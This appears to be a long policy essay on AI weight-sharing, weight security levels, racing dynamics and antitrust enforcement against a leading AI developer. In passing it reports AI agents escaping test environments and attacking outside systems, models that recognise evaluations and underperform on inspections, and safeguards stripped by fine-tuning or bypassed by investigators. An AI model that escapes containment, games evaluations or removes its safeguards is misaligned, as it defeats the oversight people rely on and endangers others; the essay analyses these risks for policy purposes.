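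The Charter survived OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but the company's more recent statements differ in emphasis. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) says that OpenAI has become less concerned with AGI than when it wrote the Charter. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, the principles Altman published in April 2026 say OpenAI may at times have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before it goes further. Working together on safety is a much smaller commitment than ceasing to compete. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing just as a rival approaches AGI.

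A government could attach conditions to such a promise. The follower would lend its staff and chips to the leader to make the final stages of development safer. In exchange, the leader would accept inspectors from the follower and deposit its weights where the follower could obtain them if the leader broke the agreement.

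## Limiting theft, misuse and racing after weights are shared

Sharing weights gives thieves more places to steal a model from and lets each recipient remove the model's safeguards. It may also tempt developers to skimp on safety as their capabilities become more similar. A government can reduce these dangers by choosing few recipients and setting strict conditions, but it has to do so before the transfer because it can't get the weights back.

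### Why the weakest holder matters most

Sharing weights raises the risk of theft because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose four companies hold the same weights and each has an independent 5% chance per year of having them stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, compared with 5% if only the leader had a copy.

If one of the four holders has a 20% risk instead, the total rises to 31.4%. Even if the other three spent heavily to cut their risk from 5% to 1%, the total would still be 22.4%. Bringing the weak holder down to 5% would lower the total more and probably cost less, because basic precautions are cheaper than advanced ones. The calculation also assumes that each holder's risk is fixed, but a thief would look for the weakest holder and target it.

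RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding an extra, less secure copy. Such a copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. Extra copies can also exist outside rivals' data centres. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops.

A thief who steals the weights doesn't necessarily get the methods that produced them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that these methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can be passed on in a brief conversation. So if the leader's engineers help a recipient set up the model, they may give away more than the law requires. The worst thief for the balance of power would be a state with many chips, since it could run the model on a large scale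 without having accepted any conditions.

### How secure the companies are

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and secure logins |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
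| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

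METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies cover weight security, but a policy doesn't show what level of security a company has reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written after the launch of Mythos Preview, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures close to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting outgoing data, although Anthropic enforces the data limit through its network rather than in hardware. This is one commentator's estimate, not an audit, but it fits Anthropic's 2025 description of its weight protections as a defence against non-state attackers.

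The essay also reports that an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. Reaching a model is much less serious than stealing its weights, but the case shows how a partner can expose a company that protects its own systems well.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what SL5, a stronger level of security, would require, with the aim of making it achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is intended mainly for a company close to fully automating its AI research, the stage at which weight-sharing would matter most.

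Secure buildings and chips take years to plan, and the group behind the draft wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. In the example of companies A and B, A's lead passes 10 index points about 17 days after A automates its research. Likely recipients therefore have to build secure facilities long before anyone knows whether a transfer will be necessary, and most would not pay for them themselves. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. The programme could also pay for the recipients' facilities.

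### What secured hardware can prevent

The draft standard would keep the weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves" with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Because the weights of a leading model fill a very large file, this limit would make copying them out slow. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the outgoing link carries 1 megabyte per second, a thief would need the whole link for 23 days, long enough that inspectors should notice.

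The limit also restricts honest use. At about four bytes per token, the same link carries 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 copies each writing 50 tokens per second. A company that wanted a million copies to do research would need a much faster link or have to keep most of their output inside. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful and nearly harmless to ordinary work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Under the draft, the leader would also have to send each new version to its rivals on encrypted drives, because the file would be too big for the link.

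The secured chips described earlier decrypt weights only inside the chip, which helps against hackers who take over the surrounding computer and employees who try to copy the file. However, Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in existing chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on a protected area of the ordinary processor next to them, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security claims. That exclusion is a serious problem for weight-sharing, because the recipient owns the building and has time to take the chips apart. A user might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

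Even chips that worked perfectly couldn't stop distillation, or keep a recipient from using the model for a harmful purpose that looks like ordinary work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates models that run only on particular hardware at a low stage of readiness, meaning that no working prototypes exist. For now, a government should choose recipients as if each would end up with a readable copy of the weights.

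### Safeguards that a holder can remove

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, which changes the same weights that store its other skills. Anyone who holds the weights can weaken the refusals with further training, and can also run the model without the developer's filters.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that existing protections against tampering are inadequate, since someone can undo a model's safeguards within minutes using very little training data. Gomes adds that earlier researchers had done the same to a closed model whose owner sold further training as a service. But the owner of a closed model can at least inspect the training data before using it. Barnett and colleagues also rate models that resist retraining as low in readiness.

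A large company that receives weights has more to lose from committing a crime than an anonymous hacker does, but its executives might still use a version without safeguards to plan a coup. Sharing weights makes it less likely that one group will have a model nobody else can match, but it increases the number of companies where a few people could misuse the shared model. Each recipient therefore needs the same kind of inspection as the leader.

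A recipient that is new to a model could also leave its safeguards off by mistake, since even a developer of such safeguards has done so. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

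### Why nobody can recall a transfer

A transfer or leak of weights is permanent because a regulator can't be sure that recipients have deleted every copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. A leaked model soon falls behind the leader's newest one, so it has less effect on the lead over time. It can still help someone make a weapon, though defenders may have better protection by then.

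Gomes argues that restricting weights also creates dangers. According to figures cited in the paper, only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the chips that AI needs, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance. A country that can't download a model has to depend on a few foreign companies and send them its data. Restrictions may also push users towards smuggled chips and less supervised providers. In 2025, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

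This is a good argument for letting people everywhere download models somewhat behind the frontier, but a much weaker one for sharing the leader's newest model, which most of these countries couldn't run many copies of anyway. Gomes doesn't propose unrestricted release either, and would rely on chips that check what they are running. Barnett and colleagues rate that technology as immature too. Sharing with named rivals makes power less concentrated among developers, but it does little for countries that have none.

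### A model of racing and safety

Giving rivals better weights may make them safer, because they start from a model the leader has already tested, but it may also make everyone hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

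A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it would now win with a less safe AI, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

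s = μ/(en)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Safety falls as teams or enmity increase. It rises with *μ*, because a high *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the result depends on the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

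s = Δ/e

so this is as safe as the leader can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. The table uses the model's formulas to give the chance of disaster when *μ* is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
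| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |

More teams mean more danger in all of these examples, but in the model, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win against four others.

The risk also rises in every row when teams know more about capabilities. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for everyone to know everyone's capability than for each team to know only its own, but it is always at least as safe for no team to know any capability, even its own. This is a problem for the safeguards, because they depend on a regulator measuring the lead. The regulator should keep exact scores confidential where it can, though everyone would learn from a release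 of weights from escrow that the leader was far ahead.

### When sharing slows a race

The last formula implies that sharing makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If the leader is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. If sharing halves the lead and leaves enmity unchanged, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. If sharing halves enmity too, the safety level stays at 0.6.

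Before the single transfer described earlier, Company A is three months ahead of Company B, so it could pause for up to three months to make its model safe without losing first place. After the transfer, A is 6.25 points ahead. It gains that many points in half a month at the tenfold pace, so it can pause for only about two weeks.

Enmity between companies should fall when losing does them less harm. If every company knows that it will keep receiving the winner's weights on fixed terms, it has less reason to take risks to come first. A single emergency transfer shrinks the lead but leaves the winner free to keep its next model, so it could make the race worse. A law passed well in advance would be better, because companies would know from the start that nobody could keep a large lead, provided they believed the government could enforce it.

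Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams through shared technology, joint projects and common aims. They also recommend encouraging teams to merge, but merging would leave fewer rivals able to check the leader. Sharing can instead add rivals, since a company that had dropped out may return to the race once it has the leader's weights. If sharing halved enmity but raised the number of serious contenders from two to five, the risk when each team knows its own capability would rise from 33.3% to 44.4%. Limiting sharing to two or three recipients would reduce both this effect and the risk of theft, while leaving the leader with more than one rival.

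National borders also limit what sharing weights can achieve. An American law might reassure American companies about one another, but it would not entitle China to the leader's weights. The race between countries would continue, and the American leader might have less time for safety work because a domestic rival would also be close behind.

A legal minimum for safety lowers the risk in the model, even if enmity stays the same. With five teams, full enmity and no information, each team in the table chooses a safety level of 0.4. If inspectors hold every team to at least 0.8, they all choose exactly 0.8, and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. The minimum has to cover every serious contender, because a team outside the law could go below it and win.

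The model assumes that one team wins everything and that only the winner's precautions matter. It also assumes that precautions never help a team in the race, though real customers may prefer a safer product, and that a losing team never receives the winner's AI. The formulas are therefore more useful for showing whether a policy raises or lowers the risk of a disaster than for estimating that risk.

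Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the model predicts. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some made pausing depend on what competitors did. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but says it can't commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. This doesn't prove that rivalry alone was responsible, since companies may also have commercial reasons for dropping such promises.

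### Conditions for recipients

A regulator should keep checking recipients after it has approved them. The table sets out a possible list of conditions.

| Condition before a transfer | How inspectors could check it | Sign that transfers should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Security at least as good as the leader's | Hire experts to try to steal a dummy model | Large unexplained data flows, or a copy found elsewhere |
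| Few people can reach the weights, and two must approve each sensitive step | Examine access logs, including contractors' | One person gets around the approval rule |
| Inspectors can examine every retrained version | Compare logged training with chip-hours | Hidden training runs or refusal of an inspection |
| The recipient meets the same minimum safety standard as the leader | Repeat a sample of its tests | It skips tests to release a model sooner |
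| The recipient is independent of the leader and the other recipients | Review ownership and contracts | A merger or an exclusive deal |

Some likely recipients would need to improve a lot. The Future of Life Institute told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, four of the nine companies it graded, to publish a full safety framework. Inspectors need a framework to know what a company has promised to do, though having one wouldn't prove that the company is safe.

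The law should set the same security level for every holder of the weights, including the leader. The requirement could start at SL3 and rise to SL4 before models take over most of their developers' research. Demanding SL5 instead would probably block every transfer until at least 2028, while the leader kept its weights under security that doesn't meet SL5 either. SL3 and SL4 would leave a considerable risk of theft by a state, so the government should order a transfer only if the danger from the leader's advantage is greater than that risk.

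Stopping transfers means withholding the next version and, if the hardware is secured, switching off the current one. Either step could seriously harm an honest company. At the tenfold pace, even a short suspension could leave a recipient too far behind to compete.

The regulator should suspend a recipient only on specific evidence, and the suspension should lapse after a few days unless an independent body confirms it. Other recipients should continue to receive weights during a suspension, so that the leader gains little by raising a false alarm about one company. If thieves have already taken a version, withholding that version from honest rivals no longer protects it. The regulator should hold back only later versions, and only from the company that lost the weights, until that company has fixed its security.

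## Enforcing the obligations on a powerful leader

A leader has a strong reason to break any rule that would shrink its advantage. To enforce such a rule, a government needs legal authority, a way to detect breaches, a penalty that outweighs the gain from cheating, and enough speed to act while the lead still matters. The monopoly cases against Microsoft and Google suggest that speed is the hardest of these to achieve.

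### What existing law can compel

American law doesn't forbid a company from being far ahead of its rivals. To win a monopolization case under the Sherman Act, the government has to prove that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improperly excluding rivals. Courts are also reluctant to make companies supply their competitors. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta quoted a Supreme Court warning against any duty to deal that a court cannot "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise".

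A leader that built the best model through its own research would therefore probably break no law by keeping it to itself. Prosecutors would have a better case if it abruptly cut off a rival it had profitably supplied, or paid cloud companies not to host competitors, but they would still have to prove monopoly power. Goldstein and Salib note that antitrust lawsuits mostly rely on evidence about the current market. If followers were a few months behind, that evidence would show competition. In an intelligence explosion, it might not show a monopoly until the leader was already far ahead.

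Once the government has proved a violation, courts resolve doubts about the remedy in its favour, but they still want evidence that each measure would help. Judge Mehta refused to make Google share its advertising data because the government hadn't shown how this would increase competition. A court asked to order weight-sharing would probably want similar evidence, and no past case provides it.

European law also punishes the abuse of a dominant position rather than the position itself. A company that wants access to a dominant firm's asset normally has to show that it can't compete without that asset. In 2025 the EU's highest court relaxed this test for platforms that their owners had built for others to use. The European Commission would probably find it easier to compel API access than weight-sharing, because an API is arguably such a platform, while weights that the leader has never shared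 are not.

| Legal basis | United States | European Union | What it could compel in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly law | Sherman Act | Article 102 of the EU treaty | Access, after proof of illegal conduct; weight-sharing untested |
| Rules for large platforms | No federal law | Digital Markets Act (DMA) | Search data from Google; AI models only as part of a listed service |
| Licence to develop AI | None | None | Nothing without a new law |
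| Procurement terms | By contract | By contract | Whatever the leader accepts to win the sale |
| Emergency production powers | Defense Production Act | Crisis laws, mainly for scarce goods | In the US, priority for government orders; transfers to rivals untested |
| AI safety law | State disclosure laws | AI Act | Information, and in the EU tests or withdrawal from the market |

An access mandate or weight-sharing duty that applied without proof of wrongdoing would need new legislation in both places. The simplest legal form would be a licence to develop the most powerful models, with these duties as conditions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Senate proposal to license systems above a certain amount of computation. Under a licensing law, a regulator would only have to prove that the leader had broken a condition.

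Procurement terms need no new law. A defence ministry could refuse to buy from any company that doesn't accept audits, promise equal service or deposit its weights with a custodian. But it has to set these terms while several companies want the contract, because a leader with no close competitor could reject them and still expect the ministry to buy.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American president make companies put defence orders first. A president could plausibly use it to reserve some of the leading project's chips for the military. Using it to give competitors the project's weights would stretch a law written for military supplies. The Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property, so the government might also owe compensation, which is another reason to pair weight-sharing with a licence fee. Because the power belongs to the president, a president could also use it to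 get exclusive personal access.

### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection and competition law. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency began investigating these companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked outside systems.

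The FTC then sent each company a 50-page demand for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) revealed these demands on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency planned to send demands to more organisations and had not yet announced any findings.

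The FTC's investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is about harm to consumers. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, contrasts it with the FTC's 2024 inquiry into whether partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers affected competition. The current investigation is therefore unlikely to produce an order to sell access or share weights. The FTC's power over deceptive practices could still be useful if a leader publicly promised customers its best model and secretly sold them a worse one.

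### Microsoft's protocol licences

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. An appeals court overturned that order a year later, but agreed that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. The Justice Department settled, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved most of the settlement in November 2002.

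Windows computers in an office exchange messages with servers, which store files and check passwords. Competitors needed to know the rules for these messages, called protocols, to make servers that worked smoothly with Windows. The judgment required Microsoft to license its protocols on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Microsoft did not have to give competitors Windows itself, so the remedy was closer to an access mandate than to weight-sharing.

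A technical committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee could read Microsoft's source code and interview its staff, but the government could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court.

Microsoft offered licences quickly, but its descriptions of the protocols were incomplete and hard to use. It spent years rewriting them, while the committee's engineers tested them by trying to build working software. The judgment was meant to last five years, but the court extended it until May 2011, largely because of this delay.

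Windows still ran on about nine in ten personal computers at that point. Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, had fallen from over 90% of the market to about half, but it lost users mainly to Firefox and Chrome, which didn't need the protocol licences. The judgment also stopped Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted competing software. This may have helped new companies grow, though that effect is hard to separate from the effect of the internet's rise.

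The European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose similar information in March 2004 and fined it €497 million. It added fines of €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008 because Microsoft had not complied properly, though a court later cut the last one to €860 million. In December 2007, more than three and a half years after the order, the makers of Samba, a free program that lets other computers act as Windows file servers, got the documentation for a single payment of €10,000.

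### Google's duty to help its competitors

The Justice Department and several states sued Google in October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make its search engine the default. In 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share data and search results with competitors.

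The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to give qualified competitors a list of the web pages in its index, including when it last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. Google must also share, at least twice, the data on users' behaviour that it uses to build some of its ranking models. It can charge only the marginal cost of both. But it can keep its algorithms and finished language models, so competitors get materials for building their own systems rather than a copy of Google's.

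The judgment also gives competitors the right to buy Google's search results through an API for five years. In the first year, a competitor can use them for at most 40% of its American queries. The limit then falls, so that competitors have to invest in their own search engines. Automatically generated queries don't qualify, which prevents the kind of bulk collection used in distillation.

Google must deliver these results to competitors as quickly and reliably as it does to its other customers, but it doesn't have to match the service its own search engine gets. An AI access mandate with this wording would let the leader keep a faster service for its own researchers.

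To qualify, a competitor must meet security standards, accept audits, pose no risk to national security and have a plan to compete. Google wanted the government to recertify competitors every year, but the government objected to the red tape. Mehta agreed with Google because a dishonest company may already have misused the data by the time it is audited. This argument is even stronger for weights. Mehta refused to add general bans on retaliation and circumvention because he found them too vague, so lawmakers who want such bans need to specify the conduct they forbid.

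In January 2026 Google asked Judge Mehta to delay the data-sharing during its appeal. Google argued that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had them, according to PC Gamer's *'People use Google because they want to, not because they’re forced to'*. Mehta refused for the time being because sharing was still months away, according to Business Standard's *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*. The government must give 45 days' notice before sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a delay.

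The judgment took effect on 3 February. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reports that by late May the new technical committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that on 30 October, more than six years after the lawsuit began, Mehta expressed concern that the preparations were still dragging on. In mid-November the committee was still advising him on whether AI companies could receive Google's search results. It thought they could, but should be barred from using the results to support their models' answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026).

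Both sides have appealed. Google wants to overturn the whole ruling or at least exclude AI companies, which it says don't need its help. The government argues that Google should no longer be allowed to share advertising revenue with Apple, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

| | Microsoft | Google search |
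|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | May 1998 | October 2020 |
| First ruling that the company broke the law | April 2000 | August 2024 |
| Judgment with the final remedies | November 2002 | December 2025 |
| Time from lawsuit to judgment | 4½ years | Just over 5 years |
| What competitors get | Communication protocols | Index data, user data and search results |
| Progress on sharing | Usable documentation took years | Still preparing 11 months later |

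There is no sign yet that the Google judgment has changed the market. In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) expects little from the judgment's limits on default contracts, because no competitor can outbid Google for them. Soon after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini models into its assistant Siri. Sharma has more hope for the sharing remedies if the data are recent, the price is close to cost and competitors can combine the data with their own systems.

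### Europe's faster route to the same data

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts duties on large platforms, such as sharing search data, without first requiring proof that they broke the law. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that the European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 because it was dissatisfied with how Google proposed to comply with the data-sharing duty. In July, the Commission adopted detailed terms that include AI services with a search function.

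Google had wanted to strip more than 90% of unique queries from the data. Under the final terms, competitors get daily records for five years at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). They can license the data from January 2027, a year after the proceedings began. Google has been subject to the general duty since March 2024, so competitors will have waited almost three years for useful data. Google has appealed and asked the court to suspend the order.

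The Digital Markets Act (DMA) saved the European Commission time because the Commission didn't have to prove that Google had a monopoly, only decide how Google should comply. The Commission could not simply use the DMA to make an AI company sell its best model, because the law covers a fixed list of services, which includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but not AI models as such.

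### Detecting a breach

Suppose a law requires the leader to sell its best model and reserve 30% of its computing capacity for customers. Inspectors could test the first duty by giving the same kinds of task to the model staff use and the model customers buy. If the staff's model solves 80% of the tasks and the customers' model 75%, inspectors need about 530 tasks for each model to reduce the margin of error on the gap to five percentage points. With only 100 tasks each, the margin would be nearly 12 points, so they couldn't tell a five-point gap from chance.

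The leader could beat this test by training its internal model to do badly on anything that looks like an inspection. In one of Wasil and colleagues' scenarios, a model can recognise when people are evaluating it. Inspectors could instead rerun tasks that staff gave the model the week before and compare the new answers with the recorded ones.

To check the 30% reserve, inspectors can compare the chips running customers' jobs with the total. But the leader could exaggerate how much computing each copy of the model uses. If it can run a million copies, customers should get 300,000. By claiming that each copy uses 20% more computing than it does, the leader could provide only 250,000 and keep the capacity for the other 50,000, which is 5% of its total and five times what the plotters use in Davidson's scenario. It could also route its own research through a friendly company that poses as a customer.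 Inspectors should therefore measure how much computing each copy uses themselves and find out who owns the largest customers.

Test purchases show what an ordinary buyer gets. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, secretly tested whether four AI services would help plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators got past each service's safeguards in less than 12 hours. The GAO acknowledged that it ran too few tests to compare the services, and inspectors looking for unequal access would need to run many more.

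The services suspended some of the investigators' accounts, which shows that a seller can notice unusual buyers. A dishonest leader could go further and give suspected inspectors better service than everyone else. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A regulator could avoid this by asking real customers for a random sample of their past requests and rerunning them on the leader's internal system.

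Logs can show who used the internal model and when. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and an outside custodian receives every entry immediately, nobody can later delete or change an entry unnoticed. But this doesn't reveal unlogged uses or entries that were false from the start.

Employees may know about both. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government regularly interview staff and set up a hotline run by people who understand AI. In their scenario, worried employees don't know whom to contact. California's SB 53 mainly protects whistleblowers who work on safety risks, so it might not protect an engineer who reports that customers are getting a slower model. Whistleblowing also becomes less likely as AI replaces staff. A rival could also plant a false report, so inspectors need other evidence before they punish anyone.

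These five checks aren't independent. If they were, and each had a 40% chance of catching a breach, together they would catch it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But a secret data centre would defeat the model comparison, the chip count, the test purchases and the logs, leaving only the assumed 40% chance that someone talks. Inspectors can look for such a site by checking chip makers' sales records and electricity use.

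Regulators can also make the mistake of auditing the companies that receive access but not the leader that must provide it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* that search engines must pass external audits before they can license Google's European data, but nobody outside Google audits the figures it reports for its costs and data filtering. An AI mandate could repeat this mistake by checking recipients' security while trusting the leader's account of what it owes them.

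### Penalties that hurt

The European Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 in two other DMA cases. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so the fines equalled roughly one day's revenue. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches. The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher.

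A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from cheating. If a leader with revenue of $100 billion has a 50% chance of being fined 10% of that revenue, the expected cost is $5 billion. Davidson's monopolist might eventually take nearly half of world output, or roughly $55 trillion a year. Even a 1% chance of earning that for one year would be worth $550 billion.

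Delay weakens fines further. If the leader's revenue triples every year, a fine of 10% of its revenue in the year of the breach would equal less than 0.4% of its revenue three years later. Lawmakers could base the fine on revenue in the year of payment, or charge a rising amount for every day the breach continues.

They should also use penalties that directly reduce the leader's capabilities. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' photos. Deleting the leader's best model would protect others from it but waste a valuable technology. If the weights are in escrow, the custodian could release them to rivals after a serious breach. A court could also order independent cloud companies to stop running the leader's internal jobs. Neither step requires the leader's cooperation, whereas a powerful company could refuse to pay a fine.

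Executives should face personal penalties too. A chief executive may be more willing to risk shareholders' money than prison. The threat of prison wouldn't deter someone who expects to control the courts before the trial.

### A leader the government depends on

Officials may be unwilling to use a strong penalty against a company whose AI protects their country's computer systems. Suppose letting the leader keep breaching its obligations would do 30 units of harm, but suspending its model would do 50 because the government would lose its best defence against hackers. The government would probably back down, and the leader would know this. If a rival's model could do four-fifths of the work, a suspension would do only 10 units of harm, less than the breach would, and the threat would be believable.

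A close rival makes every penalty more credible, and an access mandate and weight-sharing help keep a rival close. Governments can also protect themselves by using at least two suppliers and running some models on their own chips. They should practise switching suppliers, because an untested backup may not work in an emergency.

Several enforcers are harder for a leader to win over than one. Mehta made the technical committee in the Google case an "instrument" of the Justice Department, according to Courthouse News, so its influence depends on a department that answers to the president. But states are also plaintiffs in that case. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that California has passed its own ban on monopolisation, which takes effect in 2027. The state's attorney general could therefore sue a leader even if the federal government preferred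 to protect it. Rivals and customers could also be given a right to sue.

Governments can also abuse enforcement, since a president who could punish one company and spare another would have power over both. Before selling shares to the public in late 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company began presenting to investors. OpenAI had also received a subpoena, so the demand doesn't prove political motives.

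Companies also influence the rules through lobbying. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that the law Amodei called for in November would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The wait would apply to his own company too and could slow an intelligence explosion. But the article doesn't mention any duty to sell access or share weights. A leader can sincerely support safety rules while opposing rules that would strengthen its competitors.

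A leader might also threaten to move abroad. Its staff could leave fairly quickly, but new data centres would need land, electricity and permits, and the government could restrict exports of chips and weights. The threat is stronger against a place that provides customers but few chips. A leader that earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU might give that up to avoid sharing its model. During an intelligence explosion it might care even less about the lost revenue, because the model would be worth more in the leader's own research than in sales.

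### A state-run or foreign leader

Fines can't discipline a project that the government runs, because the money would only move between public accounts. American competition law generally doesn't apply to federal agencies either. The legislature could withhold the project's budget, make its funding depend on inspectors' reports, or require the project to deposit its weights with a body that the president doesn't control. These measures all depend on the president obeying the law, so they have to be in place while other institutions can still resist him.

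A leading AI project can ignore a foreign court's orders unless it wants something from that court's country. The EU can ban the project's products, but a ban only gives Europeans less access to the best AI. The EU would put more pressure on the project by holding up supplies it needs to grow. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Blocking sales of those machines would slow the project over several years, but it wouldn't affect the chips the project already has.

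Two countries might instead agree in advance that whichever leads will sell the other access to its AI. Each would need a way to punish a breach, perhaps by cutting off chips or materials. A country that expects to lead would have little reason to sign.

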